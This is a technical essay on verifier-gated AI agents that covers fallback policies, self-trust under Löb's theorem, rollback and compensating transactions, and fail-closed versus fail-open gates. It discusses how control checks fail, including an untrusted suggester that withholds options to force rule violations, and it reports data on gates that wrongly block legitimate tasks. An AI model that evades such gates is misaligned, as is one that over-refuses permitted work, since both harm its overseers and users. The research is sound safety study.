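2. By the architecture condition, after each o′ the successor either takes its fallback or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
3. By the soundness condition, that proof is correct. Either way, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)).
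4. Multiplying by P(o′) and adding up gives EU(o, a) ≥ Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′fb(o′)).
5. By the fallback condition, the right side is at least EU(o, πfb(o)).

Suppose the successor will see rain with probability 0.4 and sun with probability 0.6. Its fallback is worth 0.45 in rain and 0.60 in sun, or 0.54 on average. The parent can then prove that building the successor is worth at least 0.54, which is more than the 0.50 the parent's own fallback is worth. If the new suggester later finds an action worth 0.90 in sun, the successor is actually worth 0.72, but the parent's proof does not depend on this.

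### When installation can fail

Few real agents could prove the installation condition. Soares mentions cosmic rays, unexpected failures and other agents that are trying to control the same thing. A relaxed version of the proof drops this condition and builds the risk of failure into the fallback condition:

p·F + (1 − p)·B ≥ V.

Here p is the probability that installation fails, F is the expected utility if it fails, B is the value of the new fallback if installation succeeds, and V is the value of the parent's fallback. The proof is much the same. If installation succeeds, the successor's expected utility is at least B, and if it fails, the expected utility is F.

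With a 10% chance of failure worth 0.2, and a parent's fallback worth 0.5, the requirement is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × B ≥ 0.5.

This gives B ≥ 0.48/0.9 = 0.5333…, so the new fallback must be worth at least 0.534, rounded up. In general, it must be worth at least p(V − F)/(1 − p) more than the old one. If the chance of failure is 50%, the new fallback must be worth at least 0.8. Above 62.5%, no fallback is good enough, because utility cannot exceed 1.

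The required value rises with each generation. If every installation carries the same risk, the next successor's fallback has to be worth at least 0.571, and the one after that 0.612. The ninth has to be worth 0.975 and the tenth would have to be worth 1.06, so the chain ends at nine. The best remedy is to make failure less harmful. If the parent keeps its old software until the new program has passed a test, and goes back to the old software if the test fails, F is close to V and the new fallback only has to be slightly better than the old one.

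The parent must also prove how bad a failure can be. A half-written successor may have no working verifier, and then nothing in its design limits what it does. If the parent can prove only that F is at least 0, the new fallback in the example must be worth 0.556. Fallenstein and Soares model the same risk as the probability that the agent's next step no longer consists of making an observation and carrying out an action.

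### Why the same theory won't do

If the successor uses the same theory as its parent (T′ = T), which is the obvious choice, the parent can't prove the soundness condition, because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving in general that its own proofs are correct. The parent still needs the condition. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation requires the parent to endorse every judgement the successor might make.

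It doesn't help to limit the condition to the statements the parent needs, namely that each action the successor might take is at least as good as its fallback. If T could prove the condition for these statements, it would also prove the statements themselves. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would then prove that the new fallback is the worst of all possible policies, and the successor's verifier would accept any action.

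A parent can use a stronger theory than its successor, with axioms stating that the successor's theory is sound. Each rewrite then leaves the agent with a weaker theory, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* removes this limit for goals such as "do not destroy the world" by using an endless sequence of theories.

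### The procrastination paradox

Giving an agent an axiom that its future proofs are correct can go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares show this with the agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or leave it alone. If it leaves the button alone, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. Pressing is worth 1, never pressing is worth 0, and the fallback is to press.

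Leaving the button alone is equivalent to installing an identical successor, so the four conditions apply:

- The successor runs the same code, so it takes only verified actions or its fallback.
- Its fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1, exactly as much as the parent's.
- Installation is certain to succeed, because nothing changes.
- The new axiom supplies the soundness condition.

The target theorem follows, so the agent has a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button. In effect, it reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent keeps proving that waiting is worth 1 and never presses the button, which makes the actual value of waiting 0.

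Now suppose the agent and its successor both use the set theory ZFC. The agent can't prove the soundness condition, so this argument for waiting fails. If the suggester offers nothing better, the agent falls back and presses the button. If ZFC is sound, the suggester also can't find another proof that justifies waiting at every step, because the agent would then wait forever and ZFC would have proved a false statement. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC solves the paradox by keeping the agent from trusting itself.

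Consistency alone doesn't prevent the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. Fallenstein notes that these theories are consistent but unsound. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of a workshop on how agents can trust their successors, reports that agents built on them put off their goals forever. Fallenstein's own theories are sound because each proves less about the next one. An agent can rely on its successor's proofs only for claims that a finite calculation would disprove if they were false. If the world is computable, "the world is never destroyed" is such a claim, because its destruction would happen at a particular time. But the agent can't rely on a proof that "somebody will eventually press the button", because however long nobody has pressed it, somebody still might.

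The argument for waiting is an induction with no base case, according to a comment in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. If the agent has only ten steps, the last one has no later step to rely on, so the agent may wait nine times but then presses the button. It also helps if waiting reduces the value of pressing. If each step of waiting reduces it by 1%, waiting once and falling back is worth 0.99, which is less than the 1 from pressing now. The fallback condition then fails, and the agent can't use this argument to justify waiting.

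### If the fallback were to do nothing

Suppose instead that the fallback is to leave the button alone. The agent now needs a proof before it may press. The proof is short, because pressing is worth 1, the maximum, so it is at least as good as not pressing, whatever not pressing is worth. A competent suggester can find this proof even in ZFC.

If the fallback is to wait and the suggester is broken or unwilling, nobody ever presses the button. The meliorizing guarantee still holds, because the agent does no worse than its fallback. If the fallback is to press, the ZFC agent succeeds even if its suggester never makes a proposal. The agent's lack of self-trust therefore prevents procrastination only if waiting, rather than pressing, requires a proof.

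Pressing the button is therefore the better fallback when the worst mistake is never to act. If the button launched a missile, the worst mistake would be to press it without good reason, so the designers should make doing nothing the fallback.

The proof for pressing was short only because pressing achieves the maximum utility. Suppose pressing is worth 0.9 and some other action might be worth 1. The suggester then has to show that doing nothing is worth at most 0.9. This is easy if "doing nothing" means doing nothing forever, which is worth 0, but much harder if it means waiting one step and then continuing as the same agent, because that agent might later find the better action.

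### The Gödel machine's fallback

A Gödel machine's fallback is to keep its present software and go on searching. Fallenstein and Soares treat this as a rewrite into an identical machine, so the fallback is a Gödel machine, whose own fallback is another Gödel machine, and so on.

One familiar difficulty is that a Gödel machine can't prove the soundness of a theory it shares with its successor. It could install a successor with a weaker theory, but then each rewrite would reduce what the machine can prove.

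The other difficulty arises even if the proposed rewrite is a simple program that proves nothing. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left, can earn at most 1 point per step, and finds a program that is certain to earn 90 points. To switch to it, the machine must prove that continuing to search is worth less than 90. But because it can't prove that its theory is consistent, it can't rule out that a later search will "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy. As far as it can tell, continuing might be worth nearly 100 points, so it rejects the program.

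Fallenstein and Soares's conclusion that the machine can never prove any action strictly better than its fallback seems slightly too strong. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, describes a machine that starts with a general problem solver, which needs a long set-up phase before it earns anything. The best possible behaviour in its environment is to press a lever repeatedly, and Schmidhuber argues that a short proof could show that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. Suppose 100 steps remain and each press gives 1 point. Starting now earns 100 points, while continuing the set-up loses at least one step, even if the machine's theory is inconsistent, and so earns at most 99. The machine can therefore prove that starting now is strictly better. If each press gives only 0.9 points and other behaviour might give 1, starting now earns 90 points but continuing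 might earn 99, so the proof fails. The conclusion thus holds for nearly all rewrites, but not for one that provably achieves the maximum at once.

The machine also can't prove that continuing is safe, because its theory might be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory could just as easily lead it to approve the worst possible policy.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

A fallback is safe only if the agent can prove a lower bound on its value, and the agent can improve on the fallback only if it can prove an upper bound. The table gives three invented examples.

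| Fallback | Proven range of its value | What the agent is sure of | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verified controller | 0.50 to 0.60 | At least 0.50 | Those proved to be worth at least 0.60 |
| Shutdown during an emergency | 0 to 0.10 | Nothing | Those proved to be worth at least 0.10 |
| Continuing as the same self-modifying machine | 0 to 1 | Nothing | Only those proved to be worth 1 |

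In a chain of successors, each fallback normally needs both a lower and an upper bound. The parent needs the lower bound when it builds the agent, and the agent needs the upper bound when it later builds its own successor. A simple, fixed program is the easiest fallback to bound on both sides.

### Later work with proofs

*Vingean Reflection* reports that researchers had found designs that avoid both procrastination and the problem with Löb's theorem, but it lists other difficulties, including the "AI suicide problem", in which most agents that act only on proofs and have a strong safety requirement would choose to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. Such an agent would choose shutdown only because its safety is easier to prove. Designers should therefore prove in advance that the agent's normal fallback is safe, rather than leave the agent to compare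 shutdown with its own future decisions.

The "notebook problem" is about whether an agent can trust its own past results. An agent proves a difficult theorem, writes down the result and reads it a week later. It can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. A verifier-gated agent can avoid this problem by storing the whole proof and checking it again, which takes extra time and memory.

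*Working through a small tiling result* describes a less demanding way to approve a successor. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should accept the chocolate, and so should every later program in the chain. Under the obvious rule, a program accepts a successor only if it can prove that all the successor's chains of successors will take the chocolate. A program with this rule can't accept a copy of itself, because it can't prove that whatever the copy proves is true.

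The solution is to redefine a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only if the successor is provably good in the same sense. A program that searches for such proofs can easily show that it meets this definition, so it accepts its own copy. It proves that later proofs will exist without having to prove that they will be correct. Concluding that the whole chain will take the chocolate still requires believing that the theory is sound. The method is also brittle, because it rejects a program that accepts a successor after proving only that a proof of the successor's goodness exists.

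*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, several of which become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that puts part of the idea into practice. The system can change its own rules for running programs, but only with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. Each change must be a conservative extension, meaning it adds behaviour without altering what existing programs do. For example, the system accepted a rule that lets a number act as a multiplication, so that the expression (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

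When the system rejects a change, it continues with its existing rules. This fallback needs no utility estimate, because the required proof compares the new behaviour directly with the old. The system can also modify its checks, but each modification must pass a check one level up. Each change comes with its own finished proof, so the system doesn't have to trust later proofs in advance. The system shows that requiring a proof for each change can work, but in a setting where "no worse than before" has an exact meaning.

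### Tiling with expected utility

Another line of work drops the requirement for proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem, which is about provability, doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues built on this in their 2025 paper on agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers an action that modifies it to the best action that doesn't.

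Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. One version chooses responses to all possible observations at once, and its tiling proof is simple. Every plan that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the two plans are worth the same if the world rewards only behaviour. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in advance and never has to trust a later one.

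A more realistic version chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose it believes that its other choice is red with probability r. Red is then worth 5r dollars and green 10(1 − r), so it chooses red if r is above two thirds. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to choose both responses together. The theorem therefore has to assume that these failures don't occur.

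Demski and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and is certain to work, whereas Soares's agent can allow for failure. The theorem further assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

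*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that last assumption. If the agent's estimate is too low by at most ε, it prefers self-modification by at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error tends to zero. To reach the best possible result without assumptions about how its choices interact, the agent has to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. It can try the behaviour a self-modification would produce without making the modification permanent. This still seems a poor guarantee for an agent that might do serious harm, because an average over many rounds doesn't limit the damage in any single one. If a combination is disastrous, the agent will eventually try it unless something else prevents it.

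According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski's work has since moved closer to what happens in leading AI companies. He now models human and AI progress as two separate reasoners with limited computing power and studies when one should trust the other.

None of these expected-utility results includes a fallback policy. They compare self-modification with the best action that doesn't involve it, but the agent has to calculate that action, whereas designers write πfb beforehand. The theorems don't specify what the agent should do if the calculation is late or the component that performs it fails, and they don't set a minimum for how well the agent does. Soares's conditions preserve a minimum level of expected utility from parent to successor, while the 2025 theorems give an agent no reason to change how it makes decisions, even if its beliefs are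 badly wrong. Because the 2025 theorems rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, an agent may still rewrite itself when the options are tied, unless designers add a rule that it keeps its present software in that case.

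## What is a safe fallback for an agent that changes software and data?

An agent that edits programs or records can often easily fall back on rejecting the change and keeping the old version. A file stays as it was until something edits it, unlike a car, which is still moving after its controller rejects a steering command. Amin's self-modifying interpreter uses this fallback, and it has nothing to undo because a rejected change never enters the running system.

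Keeping the old version is safe only if it is still acceptable and intact. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in a mail server, rejecting the repair leaves the flaw open. If the agent has already changed three of five files when a proposal is refused, the mixture may be worse than either version.

### Undoing half a change

Suppose an agent is transferring $100 between two accounts in a bank's database. It subtracts the money from one account, but the verifier rejects the command to add it to the other, so $100 is missing from the records. Databases prevent this by grouping both steps into an atomic transaction, which either takes effect completely (commits) or has no effect (aborts).

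Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes one way to do this. With every change, the system also writes a log record that contains what it needs to reverse the change. To abort, it works backwards through the log. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. (The Minotaur stayed dead.)

A verifier can control whether a database transaction commits. The agent makes all its changes inside the transaction, and the suggester supplies a proof about the result. The database commits the changes only if the verifier accepts the proof. Otherwise the transaction aborts and the data return to their earlier state.

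The proof must hold for the data at the moment the change is committed. An agent may prove that it can sell five tickets because eight are left, but other customers may buy four of them before it finishes the proof. The database can prevent this error by rejecting the sale if anything has changed since the agent read the data. That is safe, but it would block the sale even if only one ticket had gone and the proof still held. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) separates changes that invalidate an agent's action from changes that don't. In the ticket example, it would be enough to check that at least five tickets are left when the sale is committed.

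Rollback also allows a weaker check that needs no proof. STRATUS, one of the systems that *POLAR* (2026) reviews, acts in small transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and undoes the transaction if a measure of severity gets worse. This resembles the meliorizing criterion, except that STRATUS compares measured results after acting instead of proved results beforehand. The check works only if the agent can undo the action and the harm shows up in the measure before the transaction commits.

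### A payment that rollback cannot recall

Gray calls an action "real" if nothing can undo it, such as paying out cash from a machine. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, he gave the example of handing someone a dollar bill. Asking for it back is another action, and it may not work.

An agent might buy a laptop for a company with $5,000 in its account. It enters the purchase in the company's database, sends the supplier $900 by instant payment, and then submits the order to the verifier for approval. The verifier rejects it because nobody has proved that the supplier is on the approved list. If the agent rolls back the database, the company's records show $5,000 again, but the bank account contains $4,100. The rollback makes things worse, because the company may spend money it doesn't have, and the agent may pay twice because it has erased the record of the first payment.

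The bank can't simply reverse the payment either. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers that instant payments are final and that the credit union can't guarantee it will recover money sent to the wrong account. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Operating Procedures* (2023), for the US central bank's instant-payment service, provide separate messages for requesting a return and returning the money.

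The agent can still take a compensating action, which is a new action that makes up for the earlier one. It keeps the record of the payment, marks the order as cancelled and asks for a refund. If the verifier rejects 5% of orders at this stage and suppliers refund 80% of the payments, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.2 × $900, or $9 per order. The agent could avoid this loss by getting its proof before it pays.

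### Sagas

Many jobs are too long for a single transaction or involve several organisations' databases. In 1987, the computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing such a job into a series of small transactions, each with its own compensating action. They called the series a saga. If one transaction fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the ones it has already completed.

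Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the pivot. Before the pivot, the system must be able to compensate for every step. After it, the system can only go forward, so it must be able to repeat each remaining step until it succeeds. In the laptop example, the payment is the pivot. A later step such as "set the order's status to paid" is safe to repeat, but "subtract $900 from the balance" is not, because a second attempt would subtract the money again. The payment has the same problem if the bank's reply gets lost and the agent doesn't know whether it has paid. The agent can safely retry if it gives each payment a fixed identifier and the bank ignores repeats with the same identifier.

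A verifier-gated agent should therefore run every check that could end in a refusal before the pivot. It should pay only after it has a proof that covers the whole order, including the steps after the payment. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* gives the same advice for ordinary software. It also warns that compensation can fail and may not restore the original state. For example, an airline may refund only part of a fare, and restoring an old database value may overwrite someone else's later change.

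A compensating action is reliable only if the component that chooses it is reliable. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents and stores each step's inputs and results so that it can reverse the step later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for using a language model to determine which operation reverses a step and what inputs it needs, because the model may hallucinate the answer. Designers of a verifier-gated agent should therefore write the compensating actions in advance or have the verifier check them too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classifies actions beforehand by how far the system can compensate for them, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't compensate for.

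*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6%, offered any way to roll back.

### When the check itself fails

A gate fails closed if it blocks an action when the check returns no result, and fails open if it allows the action. A verifier-gated agent fails closed by definition, because it needs an accepted proof before it acts. Many gates in ordinary software fail open, sometimes without their designers noticing.

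*Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release gate that passed even though one part of it had run neither of its two checks. That part counted zero errors, the same as for a clean release, because it had examined nothing. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a similar problem on the code-hosting service GitHub, where a check that reports "skipped" satisfies a rule that the check must pass, so designers have to make missing evidence count as a failure.

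Such gates are easy to overlook. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined their own collection of checks for AI agents and found 47 that would pass if what they were supposed to check was missing. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it recognised only citations to the law reports on its list, so it never examined an invented case from any other series.

Failing closed can do harm too. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a gate for coding agents that blocks the next step unless the evidence matches the exact task, code version and report. In tests on real software bugs, with a limit of 30 minutes each, an ordinary agent fixed 14 of 20, while the agent with the gate fixed 7 of 19 and completed the approval process for none. In eight of the 19 cases, the main problem was the format of the agent's report or of its reference to the code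 change. In three others, the system couldn't find out in time what had happened to a message it had sent, and it rightly refused to resend it.

Zhao and colleagues stopped the experiment early after seeing interim results, so they treat the comparison as exploratory. But the gate approved none of seven correct repairs, so it isn't usable as it stands. Their remedy is to let ordinary software fill in the identifiers that the language model kept getting wrong, without relaxing the check. The blocked repairs still existed, so someone could have reviewed and used them later, though that would help little if attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

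Whether failing closed or failing open is better depends on how much harm each would do. Suppose a check is down for an hour, during which the agent makes 100 proposals, five of them harmful. Failing closed delays 95 good actions, and failing open allows five harmful ones. Failing closed is better if a harmful action does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a good one. That is likely for payments and deletions but not for looking up a flight time, so designers can choose separately for each type of action. However, the estimate of five has to account for an untrusted suggester's worst behavior, not just its average behavior.

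The wording of a rule can determine, by accident, whether an action is blocked or allowed when information is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns a company's written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software). A rule such as "block until the user has confirmed" fails closed, meaning it blocks the action if the record of the confirmation is missing. But "block if the ticket is basic economy" fails open, allowing the action if the ticket type is missing. The program therefore favors the first form for anything that requires permission.

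### What agents do after a refusal

When most systems for language-model agents refuse an action, they return the reason and let the agent try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) does this for an airline's customer-service agent, using small programs that check each proposed change against the database. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the verifier, which is much less reliable than a proof checker.

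*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) uses "proof" to mean current, mechanically checkable evidence, such as test results for the exact version of the code being checked, rather than a mathematical proof that the code is correct.

| System | After a refusal | If the check fails or the agent finds no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amin's interpreter | Blocks the change | Keeps the old rules |
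| Proof-or-Stop | Tries to repair the work | Reports a lesser result or stops |
| LoopSkill | Allows limited corrections to the request | Blocks |
| NOMOS | Names the rule, and the agent plans again | Blocks or allows if a fact is missing, depending on the rule |
| Reddy and colleagues | Gives a reason, and the agent plans again | Allows the action if the check crashes |
| Sah and colleagues | Allows up to three attempts | Allows the last proposal |

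*AgentSpec* (2025) lets designers choose for each rule whether the system stops the action, asks the user, takes a corrective action, or has the model reconsider. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) discusses Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one and completed more tasks as a result.

Asking the user helps only if the rest of the system waits for the answer. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six popular frameworks for building agents. Five of them could ask for approval before an action, but in all five, a parallel branch of the same run could act before the user answered. If the user then refused, it was too late to prevent that branch's action.

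Retries need a limit, and the system should retry only when that makes sense. If the check can't read a file, either the agent has produced a bad file or the check is broken. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' system, the agent tries again if it is responsible for the file, and the system stops if the file belongs to the check. They also prove that the whole job ends after at most (R + 1) × S attempts, where S is the sum of the attempts allowed for each step and R is the number of times a later failure may send work back to an earlier step. For example, five steps with three attempts each and R = 2 give at most 45 attempts.

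A retry can also replace good work with bad. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, had coding agents revise their programs repeatedly, even when the programs were already correct. The share of correct programs fell from 82% after one revision to 67% after two, although 85% had been correct at some point. An agent should therefore keep the last version that passed the check and return to it if later attempts fail.

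### How often gates block good work

Reddy and colleagues compared the actions their checks had blocked with the correct solution to each task. All 161 blocks by the cancellation check were right, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage check were wrong. Across all five checks they examined, 63 of 320 blocks (about 20%) were wrong.

Even so, the agent completed 42.0% of tasks with four of these checks, up from 29.6% without any. The airline's software would carry out a forbidden cancellation, which made the task fail, so blocking it gave the agent another chance. But in one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though in a single set of runs.

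Sah and colleagues report that their agents recovered from a refusal in 21% of cases at best and almost never in the harder tasks. This is not strong evidence against retries, because the small models they used were poor at the tasks anyway. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs without any refusal or software error, and in 18.7% of runs where the only trouble was a refusal. Allowing a third rejected proposal gained almost nothing, since only one of the 28 runs where this happened succeeded. The additional planning and checking also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed.

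How much a strict rule interferes with legitimate tasks depends heavily on the kind of work. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rules reduced forbidden changes by an airline agent from 66.3% of all its changes to 2.6%. In a set of banking tasks, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, so it blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill itself. In a workplace chat system, making a similar rule stricter stopped the 15 out of 105 attacks that had still succeeded, but completed tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required the agent to find out from a document whom to contact.

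Some checks are too inaccurate to enforce. Nguyen and Tran (2026) ran a policy verifier that logged its verdicts without enforcing them. Of the 518 actions it would have blocked, only two should have been blocked, so they kept its verdicts advisory. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites a less extreme case, in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised false alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs.

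Huang and colleagues measured the opposite error, accepting bad work. In 1,800 trials with planted faults, a simple loop let through 31 programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Adding a reviewer whose verdict wasn't binding reduced this to 14, and making the verdict binding reduced it to two. Proofs don't remove such errors entirely either, since a checker can confirm only the properties that somebody has specified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a project in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software with a proof checker as its main source of feedback. The checker confirmed 49,280 statements about the code, yet several critical defects remained.

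Designers can find many wrong refusals before they switch a gate on. Yu and colleagues test new rules on records of an agent that ran without them and count how often each rule would have blocked an action in a successful task. In one case, the policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The program turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill was overdue, which would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

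Another faulty rule blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer's identity, including the two tools it needed for the verification, so retrying could never have worked. Yu and colleagues' program detects this problem from the list of tools and exempts those two. But it examines one rule at a time, so it would miss a pair of rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

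## What should the agent do when no fallback can be proved safe?

Suppose the 100-litre tank from the earlier examples holds 95 litres and its drain is closed, so it will overflow whatever the agent does. If the agent opens the drain now, 5 litres spill onto the floor before the water level starts to fall. If it sends no command, the tank overflows after a minute and then spills 5 litres every minute. A verifier that accepts only actions proved to prevent a flood rejects the command to open the drain, so the agent falls back to sending no command, which is much worse.

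An agent can lack a provably safe fallback for three different reasons:

- Every option is harmful, as in this tank.
- A safe option exists, but nobody has proved in time that it is safe. The tank might hold only 60 litres while the suggester is still working on its proof about the drain.
- The world no longer matches the model on which the proofs rest. For example, something has blocked the drain, so the water keeps rising although the valve is open.

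These situations call for different responses, but the agent often can't tell which one it is in. Designers can prevent many such cases by keeping the machine in states it can recover from. This rules out some useful actions and works only while the model is accurate.

### Breaking the least important rule

If the agent can't obey all its rules, it can rank them and break the least important. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), an early paper on this approach, points out that most planning programs reported failure when no plan satisfied the whole specification. It instead looks for a plan that completes as many of the high-priority tasks as possible. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), another early paper, describes a test in which a driverless golf cart left its lane to overtake a stalled vehicle and then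 returned.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) developed a general version for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule gives each outcome a score, which is 0 if the outcome obeys the rule and higher the more badly it breaks the rule. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a more important rule that x breaks less badly. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car still has to choose the least bad one even if all of them are catastrophic.

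If the rules form a single list from most to least important, the agent compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The car's rules, in order, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in its lane.

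| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Overtake without returning, further out of the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stay in the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The paths are listed from best to worst. If the car just added up the scores, the last two would tie at 5, so a collision would count as no worse than waiting. Halder and colleagues instead combine the scores into one number that preserves the ranking. Here the number could be 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane. Lack of progress scores at most 6 and leaving the lane at most 3, so together they contribute at most 27 and can never outweigh a collision. The five paths then score 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48.

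When harm is unavoidable, the scores have to measure how bad it is. In an earlier example, a car on a wet road braked from 20 m/s but still hit an obstacle at about 7 m/s. If the rule scores every collision as 1, braking does not improve the car's score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body. Energy grows with the square of speed, so an impact at 20 m/s has about eight times the energy of one at 7 m/s, and braking is clearly better. In the tank, a score in litres spilled would favour opening the drain.

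Under strict ranking, a tiny difference on an important rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. Halder and colleagues compare the scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first option wins by 0.001 on the top rule, although it is fifty times worse on the other. They therefore sort scores into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h might count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, but less than exceeding it by 10 km/h. Close scores can still fall on either side of a boundary, and scores in the same band tie even if the difference between them matters. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes specifications that arrange rules in levels and also weight each rule, so that rules of similar importance can be traded off.

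The ranking can also settle moral questions that deserve more discussion. One of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that other people cause. The car then hits an object in its lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Taken literally, this ranking would also make the car accept a deadly collision that is someone else's fault to avoid a slight scrape that is its own. If designers leave two rules unranked, some outcomes cannot be compared, and the suggester can choose any of them.

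Ranking fits a verifier-gated agent quite well. The target theorem can be that the proposed action ranks at least as high as the fallback. The suggester may be able to prove this even when neither action is safe. For the tank with 95 litres, the suggester only has to prove that opening the drain spills less water than leaving it closed.

However, designers must not let the agent break a rule merely because nobody has proposed a way to obey it. Otherwise, an untrusted suggester could get any rule broken by withholding better options. Before breaking a rule, the agent needs a proof either that no option obeys all the rules or that the fallback would break something at least as important. Halder and colleagues want a human operator or an automated system to approve every deliberate violation. Without approval, their car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision, so their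 design still needs a safe fallback.

### Accepting a small risk

If a safe option probably exists but the suggester can't prove it in time, the agent could accept evidence that harm is unlikely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, grades such evidence from level 0 to level 10. Level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 is a proved upper bound on the probability of failure. At level 6, the verifier's estimate would become correct if the verifier could run forever, but nobody knows how wrong the estimate is when the verifier stops. The proposal counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, and an agent with little time may have to accept weaker evidence.

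The target theorem changes from "this action causes no harm" to "the probability that this action causes harm is at most C". To prove it, the agent has to allow for the possibility that its favourite theory of the world is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that works like this:

1. Give each theory a weight, which is its probability given the data so far.
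2. Go through the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories before it.
3. Ask each remaining theory how likely the action is to cause harm, and take the highest answer.
4. Reject the action if that answer is above C.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, and imply risks of harm of 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. The weighted average is about 2.5%, so a guardrail that used the average would accept the action if C were 5%. A guardrail with α = 0.05 keeps all three theories and rejects the action because of the 30% estimate. With α = 0.1, it drops the least probable theory, since 0.08 is less than 0.1, and accepts the action.

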